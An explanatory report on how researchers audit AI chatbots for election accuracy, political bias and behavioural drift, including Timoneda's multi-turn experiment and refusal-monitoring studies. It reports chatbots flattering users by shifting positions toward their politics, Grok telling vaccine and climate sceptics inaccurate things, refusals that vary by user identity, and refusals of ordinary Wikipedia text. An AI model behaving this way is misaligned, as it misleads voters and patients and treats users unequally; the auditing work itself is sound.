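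Such substitutions help explain why accuracy was 79% for questions from the Hindi service and at least 89% for those from every other service. The models cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news site when answering questions in Hindi. Many of the failures concerned village-level incidents and local administration, which English-language media seldom cover.

Thin coverage can also affect English-speaking voters. All six models did fairly badly on Arizona, where nearly all gave the old signature deadline, so de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that up-to-date information was hard to find. In Ohio, the accurate share ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests that the information was available but some models handled it badly. An election office can reduce Arizona's problem by taking down old pages and posting new rules where search software can read them.

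Democracy Works, which supplies voting data to Anthropic and OpenAI, argues in *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) that reliable answers depend on the information infrastructure behind chatbots. It has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the audits support it. De la Fuente and colleagues collected chatbot answers too early to measure the full effect of these data partnerships. They also warn that the partnerships focus on big national elections, which would leave voters in local and off-year elections with whatever the chatbot's search finds.

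Publishers also affect which sources a chatbot can use. The BBC tries to keep AI companies' software off its site. In the news test, Claude never cited the BBC, while Grok cited it in 28.5% of cases. Suzgun and colleagues think the difference may reflect how far each company respects the BBC's restrictions as much as how well its search works.

A chatbot's citations are a poor guide to its accuracy. Claude had the best sources in Forum AI's study and still made errors in 41% of its answers. In the June voting audit, government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and 38% of Gemini's, yet these were the two most accurate models. Readers still need to open an official link to check that the chatbot gave the right deadline.

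Campaigns now write pages for chatbots to repeat, so an answer about a candidate may simply reflect who worked hardest to influence it, Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR. Such pages presumably have the most influence in local races with little press coverage. Innovating for the Public Good found that chatbots generally cited less trustworthy sites when asked about opponents' attacks on a candidate. When asked who was winning, they often cited betting markets, where a wealthy supporter could move the odds.

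Influence operations do this on a much larger scale. NewsGuard says the Pravda network, which spreads Russian propaganda, published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to promote 207 false claims. That is about 17,000 articles per claim, far more than human readers would need, and a search for an obscure claim might find little else. But the number of articles does not measure how many chatbot answers they changed. De la Fuente and colleagues saw no sign of successful manipulation in the citations for ordinary voting questions. Government sites made up 60% of those citations, and civic non-profits another 25%.

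Answers about foreign policy may be more exposed to propaganda. Forum AI found that 35% of them cited at least one foreign outlet under state control, compared with 15% of all answers. A question about Chinese policy can justify a Chinese source, and a citation does not prove that the answer repeats propaganda. But Claude also used Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, to explain what form of government the United States has, which is harder to defend.

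Official sources can also fail. Many of the broken links in the Brennan Center's test led to pages that the US administration had removed from the Justice Department and federal cybersecurity agency websites. Norden told Hendrix that he did not know what chatbots would do if such agencies began publishing false information about elections. A company that had told its chatbot to rely on government sites would then be spreading that information itself.

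### What a search engine would have returned

None of these audits scored an ordinary search engine on the same questions, so they cannot show whether chatbots leave people better or worse informed than search engines did. States United came closest to making this comparison, though unintentionally. In February 2026, partway through the study, Google began answering many of the election questions with a list of links instead of a written summary. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6. The share of answers mentioning a state election site fell from 56% to zero, partly because a list has no text that could recommend one.

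A voter who uses a list of links may still get a deadline wrong, even though the list itself makes no false statement about it. She might open an old county page or misread the rule for postal registration. But she can see who published each page and perhaps when, while a chatbot may merge two pages into one confident sentence. Chatbots could compare better on conspiracy theories. Norden points out that people who do their own research online can usually find something to confirm what they already believe, whereas the chatbots in his test kept disputing such beliefs.

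A researcher could settle the matter by giving voters the same questions and randomly assigning each voter to a chatbot, a page of plain search results or their state's election site. She would count how many got the deadline right and measure how long they took. Scoring only the chatbot's text would miss the people who notice a mistake and those who give up on a long official page.

Plain search results are becoming a less realistic comparison because many people now read the AI summary above them. Google's summaries were among the four products that averaged about 7% wrong on voting questions in October, assuming the products answered equally often. Switching from Google to Claude that month may well have made a Michigan voter more likely to get the wrong deadline, though switching from an old county web page may have made that less likely.

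## How chatbots handle contested political questions

An auditor can check a chatbot's answer about a voter registration deadline against an official website, but she has no such reference for whether abortion should be legal. For questions like that, she can measure which position the chatbot takes, how often it takes one, and whether either depends on who is asking. Most published tests report only the position, usually as a score from left to right.

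An average score can hide differences in how chatbots treat liberals and conservatives. Suppose a researcher asks three chatbots about abortion, posing as a liberal half the time and as a conservative the other half. She scores each answer from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), and gives a 5 to any answer that takes no side. Chatbot A never takes a side. Chatbot B tells liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, which scores 8, and tells conservatives that it should be illegal in nearly all cases, which scores 2. Chatbot C takes no side with liberals but gives conservatives its own view, which scores 3 as often as 7. All three average 5 and look centrist, although B agrees with whoever is asking and C shares its views only with conservatives.

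### Tests with fixed questions

The Washington Post asked six models the same political questions in 2026 and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. It was 50% even for Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab markets as a conservative chatbot. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

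In *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, Hindi (2026) summarises the Post's test by saying that ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments. But the Post tested the models behind the chatbots, as Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* points out. The Post also added its own system prompt, which an auditor can normally do only through an API. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a LessWrong essay, quotes the prompt in full. It limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, and ruled out the first person and a title for "the essay". Few voters ask for an answer that short, and 30 words leave little room for a second argument.

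The essay repeated the test on two of the models, then removed the instructions in stages. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| Repeated with the same instructions | similar | 38% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34% | 9% |
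| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the answer labelled left-leaning and at least 30% of Republicans favour the one labelled right-leaning. That excludes, for instance, whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, where the Post counted "yes" as right-leaning. Dropping such questions makes sense in a test of partisan balance, but the published percentages suggest that it cut the list from 30 questions to 19, so Claude's 0% is based on very few questions. The Post's own results were also coarse, because with 30 questions per model, the gap between Claude and Grok was a single answer.

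The instructions and the choice of questions explain most of GPT-5.5's 80%, but a milder leftward lean remains. When the author had two newer models grade the answers more strictly, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least a slight preference for the left, though only 21% failed to give right-leaning arguments serious consideration. Of Claude's answers, 29% showed a leftward preference, and all gave right-leaning arguments serious consideration. OpenAI and Anthropic made both the graders and the models being graded, but the author also checked samples by hand.

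Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes an earlier test in which researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes. The Political Compass Test asks people how far they agree with 62 statements and places them on an economic and a social scale. Pew's Political Typology Quiz has 16 questions and a single scale from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". The researchers typed each question into a new chat, generated three answers and used the most common one. If a chatbot declined to choose, they repeated the instruction up to five times.

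Most of the mainstream chatbots answered only after one or two reminders, and those that answered scored on the left. Gemini declined throughout. Claude Sonnet 4.5, then just released, declined far more often than its predecessor and sometimes described the option it picked as arbitrary. Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier study, yet Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Truth Search, the chatbot of the social network Truth Social, scored on the left even though it cited a few conservative outlets. Arya was the most conservative of the seven on both quizzes, although its three answers differed on 42.5% of the questions.

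### Why quizzes and open questions disagree

Arya was the most conservative chatbot in one test, but half its answers in another gave only left-leaning arguments. Results for Grok also conflict. In the Post's test, more of its answers gave only left-leaning arguments than only right-leaning ones, but The Star reports that its biased answers in Forum AI's study of news questions mostly leaned right. Differences between product versions may explain some of these conflicts, but the form of the question also matters.

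A quiz forces a choice, which can exaggerate a slight preference. A model that only slightly favours "agree" over "disagree" may pick it nearly every time and score far from the centre, even if it would have answered an open question with a balanced paragraph. Repeating the instruction until the model chooses also discards the fact that it first declined. Open questions, however, can hide a preference. A commenter on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* points out that a model could always mention both sides and still always prefer the left-wing policy when asked to choose, and the Post would have counted that model as balanced.

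*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites research in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referenda. Models may show a stronger lean on broad principles than on particular laws. The paper also cites research in which models' liberal lean shrank when the prompt described a conservative user, so scores from questionnaires that describe no user may not hold for real users.

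Many models lean left, for several plausible reasons. Brookings points to training text from Reddit and Wikipedia. The LessWrong essay adds that companies build one model for the whole world, and that conservatives in many other countries support public health care, a left-wing cause in the United States. It also cites a 2024 study in which training for truthfulness alone produced a modest left-wing lean. Tests of finished models cannot separate these causes.

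### An experiment that varies the user

Timoneda designed an experiment of 7,500 conversations with six models to measure what a single score leaves out. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and Google's open model Gemma 4. Timoneda preregistered the study on 2 July 2026, fixing the questions and main analyses before collecting the data so that the results could not influence them.

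In most of the conversations, a scripted user sent seven messages before asking the main question. In the abortion script, the user was deciding how to vote, explained a view of abortion over several messages and thanked the chatbot for listening. That view varied randomly among five levels, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. In a comparison group, the user asked the question without revealing anything first. The other topics were Catalan independence, climate change, whether Nazism was evil, and whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which served as a control because nothing was at stake. Each model had 50 conversations for every combination of topic and user.

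Two LLM judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, first classified each answer as a position or a refusal. An answer counted as a refusal if it set out both sides without endorsing any view, but as a position if it stated, as the model's own view, that both sides had real merit. Many of the refusals below are therefore long, informative answers. The judges then scored the positions from 0 to 10, and Timoneda analysed refusals separately instead of treating them as centrist.

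Timoneda calls a model's overall pattern of behaviour a speech regime and writes it as:

π(e, s, τ | u, t)

π describes how the model is likely to behave when a user who appears to have politics u asks about topic t. This behaviour includes whether the model engages by taking a position (e), what stance it takes (s), and what it conveys in other ways (τ), such as through the wording of a refusal or its answer to a related question. If the user's apparent politics make no difference, π depends only on t. In the three-chatbot example, u changes Chatbot B's stance and whether Chatbot C engages.

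### Abortion

The results for abortion show how much the models differ. The last two columns give the average position among the answers that took one.

| Model | All answers that refused | Took a position with strong conservatives | Took a position with strong liberals | Position given to strong conservatives | Position given to strong liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 76% | 90% | 4.82 | 8.40 |
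| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 35% | 5% | moderate | moderate |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 14% | 24% | 0.07 | 4.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 16% | 26% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 9% | 31% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | none | none |

GPT-5.5 almost always took a position and moved it towards the user. Its first answer averaged 6.79, left of centre, when it knew nothing about the user. It moved 1.6 points towards strong liberals and 2.0 towards strong conservatives, so it accommodated both about equally. Because it started left of centre, strong liberals received firmly liberal answers and strong conservatives only a compromise, which Timoneda considers asymmetric treatment. Grok's accommodation was much more one-sided. It gave strong conservatives the total ban they wanted and strong liberals an answer slightly on the restrictive side of the middle.

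Claude's results are the hardest to interpret. It took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and in no more than 5% of its answers to anyone else, including moderate conservatives. Timoneda concludes that Claude treats users unequally by political identity. But Claude may have been reacting to the absence of exceptions more than to conservatism. The strongly conservative user in the script demands a ban with "no exceptions", and every one of Claude's replies to that message argued for exceptions, such as rape or ectopic pregnancy. A script in which a liberal explicitly defends abortion in the last week of pregnancy would help to test this.

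DeepSeek and Mistral refused about three-quarters of the direct questions, but by then they had often taken the user's side. In an analysis that was not preregistered, the judges also scored the replies to the user's earlier statements. DeepSeek's replies to the last of these statements scored an average of 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. An auditor who recorded only the answers to the test question would have missed this difference.

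Several of these averages are based on few answers. Mistral took a position with strong conservatives only about 14 times. Timoneda recalculated the results, scoring every refusal at whichever end of the scale would most weaken the pattern, and on abortion only GPT-5.5's accommodation held up. This test is extremely demanding, and the results for DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral held up under a milder one.

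The scoring also has a weakness. Timoneda compared the judges with 700 hand-coded answers, but these came from an earlier GPT model that never argued for restricting abortion. The comparison therefore cannot show how well the judges score conservative answers. The judges had excluded 555 of the 700, nearly all as refusals, and the human coder saw a slight lean towards legal abortion in 208 of those 555. Some answers that the study counts as taking no position may therefore lean slightly.

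### Other topics

Every model moved towards the user's taste on pizza. Timoneda takes this as proof that restraint on politics is the developers' choice. The result proves that the models can adapt to users and do so less on some subjects than on others, but developers may not have deliberately chosen each of those subjects. Training meant to prevent one kind of partisan answer could have unintended effects on another.

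A model's behaviour on abortion poorly predicted its behaviour on Catalan independence. On independence, Claude refused to take a position with almost everyone. DeepSeek took a position in about two-thirds of its answers, and its average score ranged from 1.74 for strong unionists to 9.81 for strong supporters of independence. Grok took a position in 56% of its answers to strong unionists and 5% of those to strong supporters of independence.

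All six models condemned Nazism, even when the user thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. On climate change, GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral stated the scientific consensus to everyone. Gemma stated it to most users, but took no position in almost half of its answers to sceptics. Grok averaged 9.64 out of 10 when given no information about the user, but 6.78 with strong sceptics. In around a quarter of its answers to sceptics, it described the warming as mostly natural and the threat as exaggerated.

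A smaller test about vaccines, with one judge, gave Grok even lower scores. On a scale where 10 means affirming that vaccines are safe and effective, it averaged 5.21 with people strongly sceptical of vaccines and 3.71 with moderate sceptics. Accommodating users' views on vaccines produces factual errors as well as political slant, and people already inclined to skip a vaccine are the most likely to receive those errors.

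What Grok infers about a user may also affect its answers on new subjects. After the abortion questions, the user asked whether people should have free access to guns. When Grok took a position, it gave strong opponents of abortion a bare "yes" 35% of the time and never gave one to supporters of abortion rights. However, the user had just asked Grok to guess their politics, which probably made this effect more likely. The overall pattern was also no longer statistically significant when Claude was the only judge.

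### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

Timoneda had already used the same abortion script with Grok 3 in February 2026, and compared those conversations with the July ones with Grok 4.3. When Grok took a position with strong liberals, the average was 9.24 for Grok 3 and 4.41 for Grok 4.3. From Grok 3 to Grok 4.3, the share of answers in which it took a position fell from 29% to 15% for moderate liberals and rose from 13% to 33% for moderate conservatives.

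With refusals scored at 5, Grok's average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72. A left–right score would therefore have shown little change, even though the positions Grok gave strong liberals moved by almost five points.

Timoneda describes the newer version as significantly more conservative, which is true of its answers to liberals. But moderate conservatives received more permissive answers than before, with an average of 3.58 instead of 1.90. The February conversations were not part of the preregistered study. Grok 3 took a position with strong conservatives only twice, so the data cannot show how its treatment of that group changed. The data also cannot show whether xAI intended any of the changes.

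### Which products these results describe

Timoneda calls the six models "deployed" systems, but used the API for GPT-5.5, Claude and Grok and ran the three open models locally. An app can answer differently from the API, so these results may not apply to ChatGPT, Claude.ai or the Grok app.

Gemma is an even weaker substitute for Google's consumer chatbot, which runs on Gemini models. A Danish study described in University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) tested Gemini and Gemma separately, and auditors who want to know what Google's users see should do the same. Gemini also seems restrained about politics, since it declined both of Brookings' quizzes and usually presented both sides when the Post tested it. But none of those tests varied the user as Timoneda did, so they can't show whether Gemini, like Gemma, avoids answering climate sceptics.

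### Less scripted conversations

*AI Pandering* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports more accommodation than Timoneda found. Its researchers had language models play users with different politics in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the chatbots moved towards their starting views in 60–90% of conversations. The chatbots also recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts, depending on the user's politics.

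This does not necessarily contradict Timoneda's finding that GPT-5.5 held firm on vaccines, because the two studies measured different things. A chatbot can maintain that vaccines are safe while praising a sceptic's questions and sounding less certain about the evidence. This would barely affect Timoneda's score for the final answer, but it would affect a measure of agreement and confidence. The 60–90% figure also measures how often the chatbots moved, not how far.

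In NPR's test, reporters posed as a liberal in Brooklyn concerned about abortion rights, an independent in Brooklyn concerned about the cost of living, and a conservative in western New York who opposed gun regulation. Every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates after first declining. Claude's first reply to the liberal described the candidates from both parties, but when she asked for the most left-leaning candidates, it named one for each race. Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI eventually gave lists to both the liberal and the conservative.

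The four chatbots therefore accommodated both sides, at least in these few conversations. The reporters had also changed the task from giving voting advice to naming the most left-leaning candidate in a race, which is largely a factual matter. But they had asked for "a quick list of who to vote on", and a voter who wrote that would probably use the answer as a recommendation.

### What the companies' own tests omit

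OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in late 2025. According to Timoneda, OpenAI uses about 500 prompts written with five different slants and grades the answers for bias, while Anthropic gives its model paired prompts asking for opposing positions and scores how even-handedly it responds. A paired test can catch a model that writes a persuasive essay for one party and a grudging one for the other. OpenAI's test can also detect some accommodation of the user's views, because a slanted question reveals something about the person asking it.

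Both tests use a single message, but accommodation can build up over a conversation. In Timoneda's experiment, DeepSeek and Mistral leaned further towards strong liberals and strong conservatives as these users revealed more of their views. Other research cited in the paper found two to three times as much accommodation after several rounds of argument as after one direct question. Claude could also do well on Anthropic's test by writing equally good essays for both sides, yet still take a position on abortion far more often with one group of users than with another.

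The omission is more serious because OpenAI's Model Spec requires an explicit instruction from the user before a model departs from objectivity. The users in Timoneda's study never gave one, yet GPT-5.5's average position on abortion differed by 3.6 points between strong liberals and strong conservatives. Its position on climate change, which is more a question of fact, hardly differed. OpenAI's test would be more informative if it covered both kinds of question with users who reveal their politics over several messages.

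Brookings criticises OpenAI for giving outsiders no way to reproduce its test and little detail about how it developed the prompts. Timoneda proposes that developers publish, for each release, how often the model takes a position, how much the user affects whether it takes one and which one it takes, and what its refusals convey. They could do this for one contested topic, one settled topic and one where nothing is at stake. The scripts already exist, so the main obstacle would be companies' reluctance to publish embarrassing results.

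### What a good answer would be

Auditors disagree about what they want from a chatbot. The Post rewarded answers that gave both sides, whereas Timoneda's climate scale gives full marks only for agreeing with the scientific consensus. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR that a chatbot should explain where candidates stand but not recommend any of them. A US executive order limits federal purchases to models that show "ideological neutrality", but, as Brookings points out, the order counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological.

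Balance works best for questions that depend mainly on values. Someone unsure about the death penalty can decide more easily after reading good arguments on both sides, and a company that reaches hundreds of millions of people has reason not to push them all the same way. But someone has to choose which sides to include. Gemini was the only model in the Post's test to offer an argument for conquering new territory, The Decoder reports, and this counted in its favour under the Post's scoring. Party positions also change. A model that had criticised tariffs in the same words for ten years would look more left-wing now because Republicans have moved.

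Accuracy is a better standard where good evidence exists. Claude's firm answer serves a parent who doubts vaccines better than Grok's sympathetic one, even if she likes it less. But accuracy settles only part of many political questions. Economists can estimate how much a tariff raises prices, but their estimates don't settle how much a country should pay to keep its steelworks open. Some users will also see deference to experts as bias, particularly if training models to be truthful does make them lean left.

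A company can limit its chatbot's influence over voters and reduce the risk of scandal by having it decline to take a side. But users then get less help, and refusals can be uneven. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. Testing the chatbot only in English would have missed the high refusal rate in Russian.

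Adapting to the user is easiest to defend when she asks for it. A conservative who wants to know which candidates oppose new gun laws should get a list that reflects her priorities, and a liberal with other priorities should get a different list. Adapting is much harder to defend when the chatbot guesses the user's politics and adjusts its opinions without telling her. She cannot tell that her neighbour got a different answer, and if millions of people hear only agreement, they may become more politically divided.

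A good answer can often combine these standards. When asked about a carbon tax, a chatbot could explain the climate science the same way to everyone, set out the main views on who should pay, and, if the user wants, list the candidates who share her priorities. This will not satisfy people who disagree about which parts of a question are settled. For example, Timoneda's scoring rules count an answer as leaning unionist if it says that Catalonia's future must be resolved within the Spanish constitution. A unionist could reasonably call that answer a neutral statement of the law, while a supporter of independence could just as reasonably say it favours Madrid.

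## How changes in a chatbot's behaviour are detected

Timoneda could compare Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 only because the February conversations were still saved when the newer version came out. Nobody can collect such answers later. Even a company that had kept an old model would need the system prompt, filters, search results and user memories from that time to recreate the conditions, and random sampling could still produce a different reply.

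Metaxa and Engler therefore want researchers to question chatbots continuously and keep the answers. They compare this to panels in education and labour research, in which the same people answer questions for years.

### The parts of a monitor

A monitor consists of a fixed set of questions, a schedule, an archive, a way to compare answers, and a rule for deciding when a difference counts as a change. A university team might ask ChatGPT the same 200 questions about voting every Monday, each in a new conversation with memory switched off. The team would store every answer in full, with the date, the model version and any sources cited.

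The team can compare some answers directly, by checking whether the deadline is still the same or counting refusals. Longer answers need another measure, and many researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two embeddings, u and v, is:

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

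The team calculates u · v by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. Each list can also be treated as an arrow in space, and ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of these arrows. The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

Researchers can use embeddings to compare thousands of answers with little computation, but embeddings do not measure how much a change matters. Replacing "6 October" with "20 October" might hardly change an answer's embedding, while adding an apology at the start could change it more. Anyone monitoring voting information should therefore check the dates separately.

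The team should also write its rule for flagging changes before it sees the answers. For example, it could flag a topic when this Monday's answers differ from those of the previous eight Mondays by more than those eight usually differ from one another. Without such a rule, someone looking through hundreds of graphs will nearly always find one that seems to show a change.

### The 2024 election study

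Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024 for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They collected over 16 million answers, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. The team wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 variations, making 12,606 prompts. One variation was the plain question, and others added a remark such as "I am a Democrat" or a request for a concise answer. The team also asked 32 questions from standard tests.

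The team divided the questions into three types to help separate changes in the models from changes in the news.

| Type | Number | Typical subject | What a change in the answers could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-independent | 158 | The debate about healthcare before 2024 | The company changed the model or its safeguards |
| Time-dependent | 415 | Which candidate voters trust on the economy | The same, or the model found campaign news |
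| Baseline | 32 | Mathematics, medicine and general knowledge | The company made a general update unrelated to elections |

Eight of the models had no web access, so campaign news could not reach them. Perplexity's model searched the web itself, and the team gave three others access to Google through additional software.

Cen and colleagues tracked the answers over time by measuring how far each day's embedding was from the average for the same model and prompt over the whole period. They found both gradual drift and abrupt changes. GPT-4o's answers changed suddenly on 2 October, when OpenAI's API moved from the May version of the model to the August version. Detecting this change was a useful check on the method, because the model had certainly changed.

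The team could not explain the steps on 3 and 24 September. The 3 September step affected several Claude and GPT models but not Gemini 1.0 Pro. Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors and are unlikely to have updated several models on the same day by chance. The team's own queries to Perplexity also switched to a different version of its model that day, so a change in the team's software might explain the shared step.

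The differences in wording were often slight. Before 3 September, when asked how men and women would vote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained that it could not predict the result. Afterwards, it typically apologised first and then gave much the same explanation. A change later that month was slightly larger. On 24 September the model declined to predict the vote by income, and the next day it added that lower-income voters may lean Democratic.

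Answers also varied for no clear reason, even though the team had set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers varied more than Claude 3 Haiku's. Anyone monitoring chatbots has to measure each model's ordinary variation before they can tell when a day's answers are unusual.

The study's design produced some of the patterns. To save money, the team cut off every answer after 128 tokens, or fragments of text. Models with web access often used those tokens to restate the question, which made their answers look artificially alike. In mid-October, the answers from GPT-4o with web search changed abruptly, but this may only reflect a rise in unfinished answers.

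Measuring distance from the average of the whole period can also hide a change. If a model switched from one stable answer to another exactly halfway through, both answers would be equally far from the average and the graph would show no step. The halfway point was about 17 September, so the method was least sensitive in the middle of the campaign. Comparing every answer with those from the first two weeks would avoid the problem.

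All 12 models are now outdated, since even the newest came out before July 2024. The team also used the API throughout, because ChatGPT and its rivals limited how many questions a user could ask and might have adapted their answers to earlier questions. The study is still useful as a record of that campaign and as a guide to building a monitor, but not as evidence about today's chatbots.

### Refusals in the summer of 2025

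AI Watchman counts how often models refuse to repeat Wikipedia pages, which is easier to interpret than a distance between embeddings. Dai and colleagues gathered 3,121 pages on 421 topics and kept the June 2025 version of each so that later edits could not affect the results. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and OpenAI's moderation API, and tested DeepSeek in both English and Chinese. They scheduled queries every two weeks because each round took about ten days.

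| System | Average refusal rate | Pages refused in some rounds but not others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 173 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 62 |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 2.4% | 92 |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 7 |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 3 |

The last column matters for detecting change. DeepSeek refused almost the same pages in every round, including about 31% of those on topics that China censors, so even a few new refusals would be notable. GPT-4.1 refused an average of roughly 120 pages per round, but 173 pages were refused in some rounds and not others, so a few new refusals would be much weaker evidence of a change.

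Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation API showed no such increase. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to pressure over the war in Gaza. But almost 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the text's length as a reason, so the model may have become less likely to repeat long pages. Refusal rates for pages about other countries' images stayed fairly stable, which is some evidence against the length explanation unless the Israel pages were unusually long.

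GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion pages rose from zero to 20% in the round dated 2 September, an increase of only two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The refusals mentioned dangerous procedural details and medical dosages. About a week later, GPT-4.1's rate reached 30%.

The number of refusals can also fall without a chatbot becoming more open. In February 2025 DeepSeek refused to repeat Wikipedia's page on Taiwan. In April it instead produced a text calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman does not count such a substitution as a refusal, so by its measure DeepSeek would have become more open. GPT-5 often offers a summary or leaves out part of a text, so its lower refusal rate does not show that users got everything they asked for.

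### False alarms

A monitor that tests many topics will flag some of them by chance. Suppose the team tests each of the 421 topics for a change and uses the usual 5% significance level. This means that a topic whose true refusal rate has not changed still has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm. If nothing has changed anywhere, the expected number of alarms in a round is:

421 × 0.05 ≈ 21

Twenty-six rounds of testing a year produce almost 550 false alarms for a single model. A journalist who looked only at the most dramatic one could write a convincing story about a change that never happened.

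The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each topic's p-value must then fall below 0.05 / 421, or about 0.00012, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the round to 5% or less. With such a strict threshold, the monitor will miss many real changes.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the 421 topics from smallest to largest p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 421, the next with 2 × 0.05 / 421, and so on. It then flags the last topic whose p-value is below its threshold, along with every topic ranked before it. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the flagged topics will be false alarms. This suits a monitor whose staff can check a few doubtful cases.

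Neither correction can make up for too little data. If the chatbot's behaviour has not changed, a page whose result differs between two successive rounds is as likely to have moved away from refusal as towards it. If two pages differ, the chance that both moved towards refusal is one in four. To pass the Bonferroni threshold, 14 pages would all have to move towards refusal, but most AI Watchman topics have only about ten pages, so two rounds with one answer per page cannot provide enough evidence of a change in most individual topics.

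Dai and colleagues dealt with this by running some of the abortion prompts 100 times each. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused to repeat the page "Abortion" 88 times, and the other 12 times it avoided repeating the page without explicitly refusing. It refused the page "History of abortion" all 100 times and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It also refused the page "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds.

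These repeats measured the refusal rates in September well, but the team had only single answers from each earlier round. Even so, the refusal rate for "Abortion" is unlikely to have been 88% all summer. At that rate, there would have been a 12% chance of no explicit refusal in one earlier round, and only a 1.4% chance of none in both of two earlier rounds. The evidence that GPT-4.1 changed is therefore fairly good. It is weaker for GPT-5, whose two new refusals first drew attention to the subject.

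A monitor could use a loose rule to find possible changes, then repeat the questions on those topics and apply a strict rule to the new answers. It should also repeat some questions many times when no change is apparent, because it cannot improve the baseline after a change. Requiring a topic to trigger an alarm in two successive rounds would cut the expected false alarms from 21 to about one, but it would miss a change that lasted only a week.

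### Why a news event does not identify the cause

AI Watchman dates GPT-5's new refusals to 2 September 2025, one day before the Texas legislature passed its bill on abortion medication. It labels answers with the day a batch finished, and a round could take ten days, so GPT-5 may have refused some of the pages in late August. This imprecision weakens any political explanation based on the timing.

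Matching events are also easy to find. AI Watchman's topics are mostly subjects of public concern, and the war in Gaza was in the news throughout the summer. If a quarter of the topics have a matching news story in any fortnight, about five of the 21 expected false alarms will coincide with a story that seems to explain them.

A real change in behaviour around the time of an event may still have another cause. OpenAI could have tightened its rules on medical dosages for all drugs, which would also have affected pages about abortion medication. The reasons stated in GPT-5's refusals fit that explanation, although models' accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable. A researcher could test it by checking whether pages about other medicines also began to trigger refusals in the same week. If only the pages about abortion medication did, a political motive would be more plausible but still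 unproven.

The team could get better evidence by publishing predictions before the next ten state legislatures vote on abortion bills, listing the votes and the rise in refusals it expects around each. If refusals rose around most of those votes but not in similar weeks without a vote, the pattern would be hard to dismiss as coincidence, though it would not prove that OpenAI had intended the changes.

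### Slow drift and changes in the apps

Political drift can be too gradual to notice from week to week. *Changing Tunes*, a 2026 study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, put 200 questions on 12 political topics to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The questions came from real changes in regulation. The answers generally stayed neutral but moved slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version of its model. They also became more hedged.

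These two trends may be connected. If the earlier answers leaned slightly left, more hedging would bring them closer to the centre, which would appear as a move to the right on a left–right scale. The average would also move right if the models argued more often for conservative policies. Looking at how the distribution of scores changed, not just the average, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

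Earlier research on ChatGPT also found a shift to the right between versions. The newer versions still had left-wing, libertarian positions overall, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, by Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, proposes a common framework for tracking such changes, because a measurement can become outdated as soon as a company updates its model.

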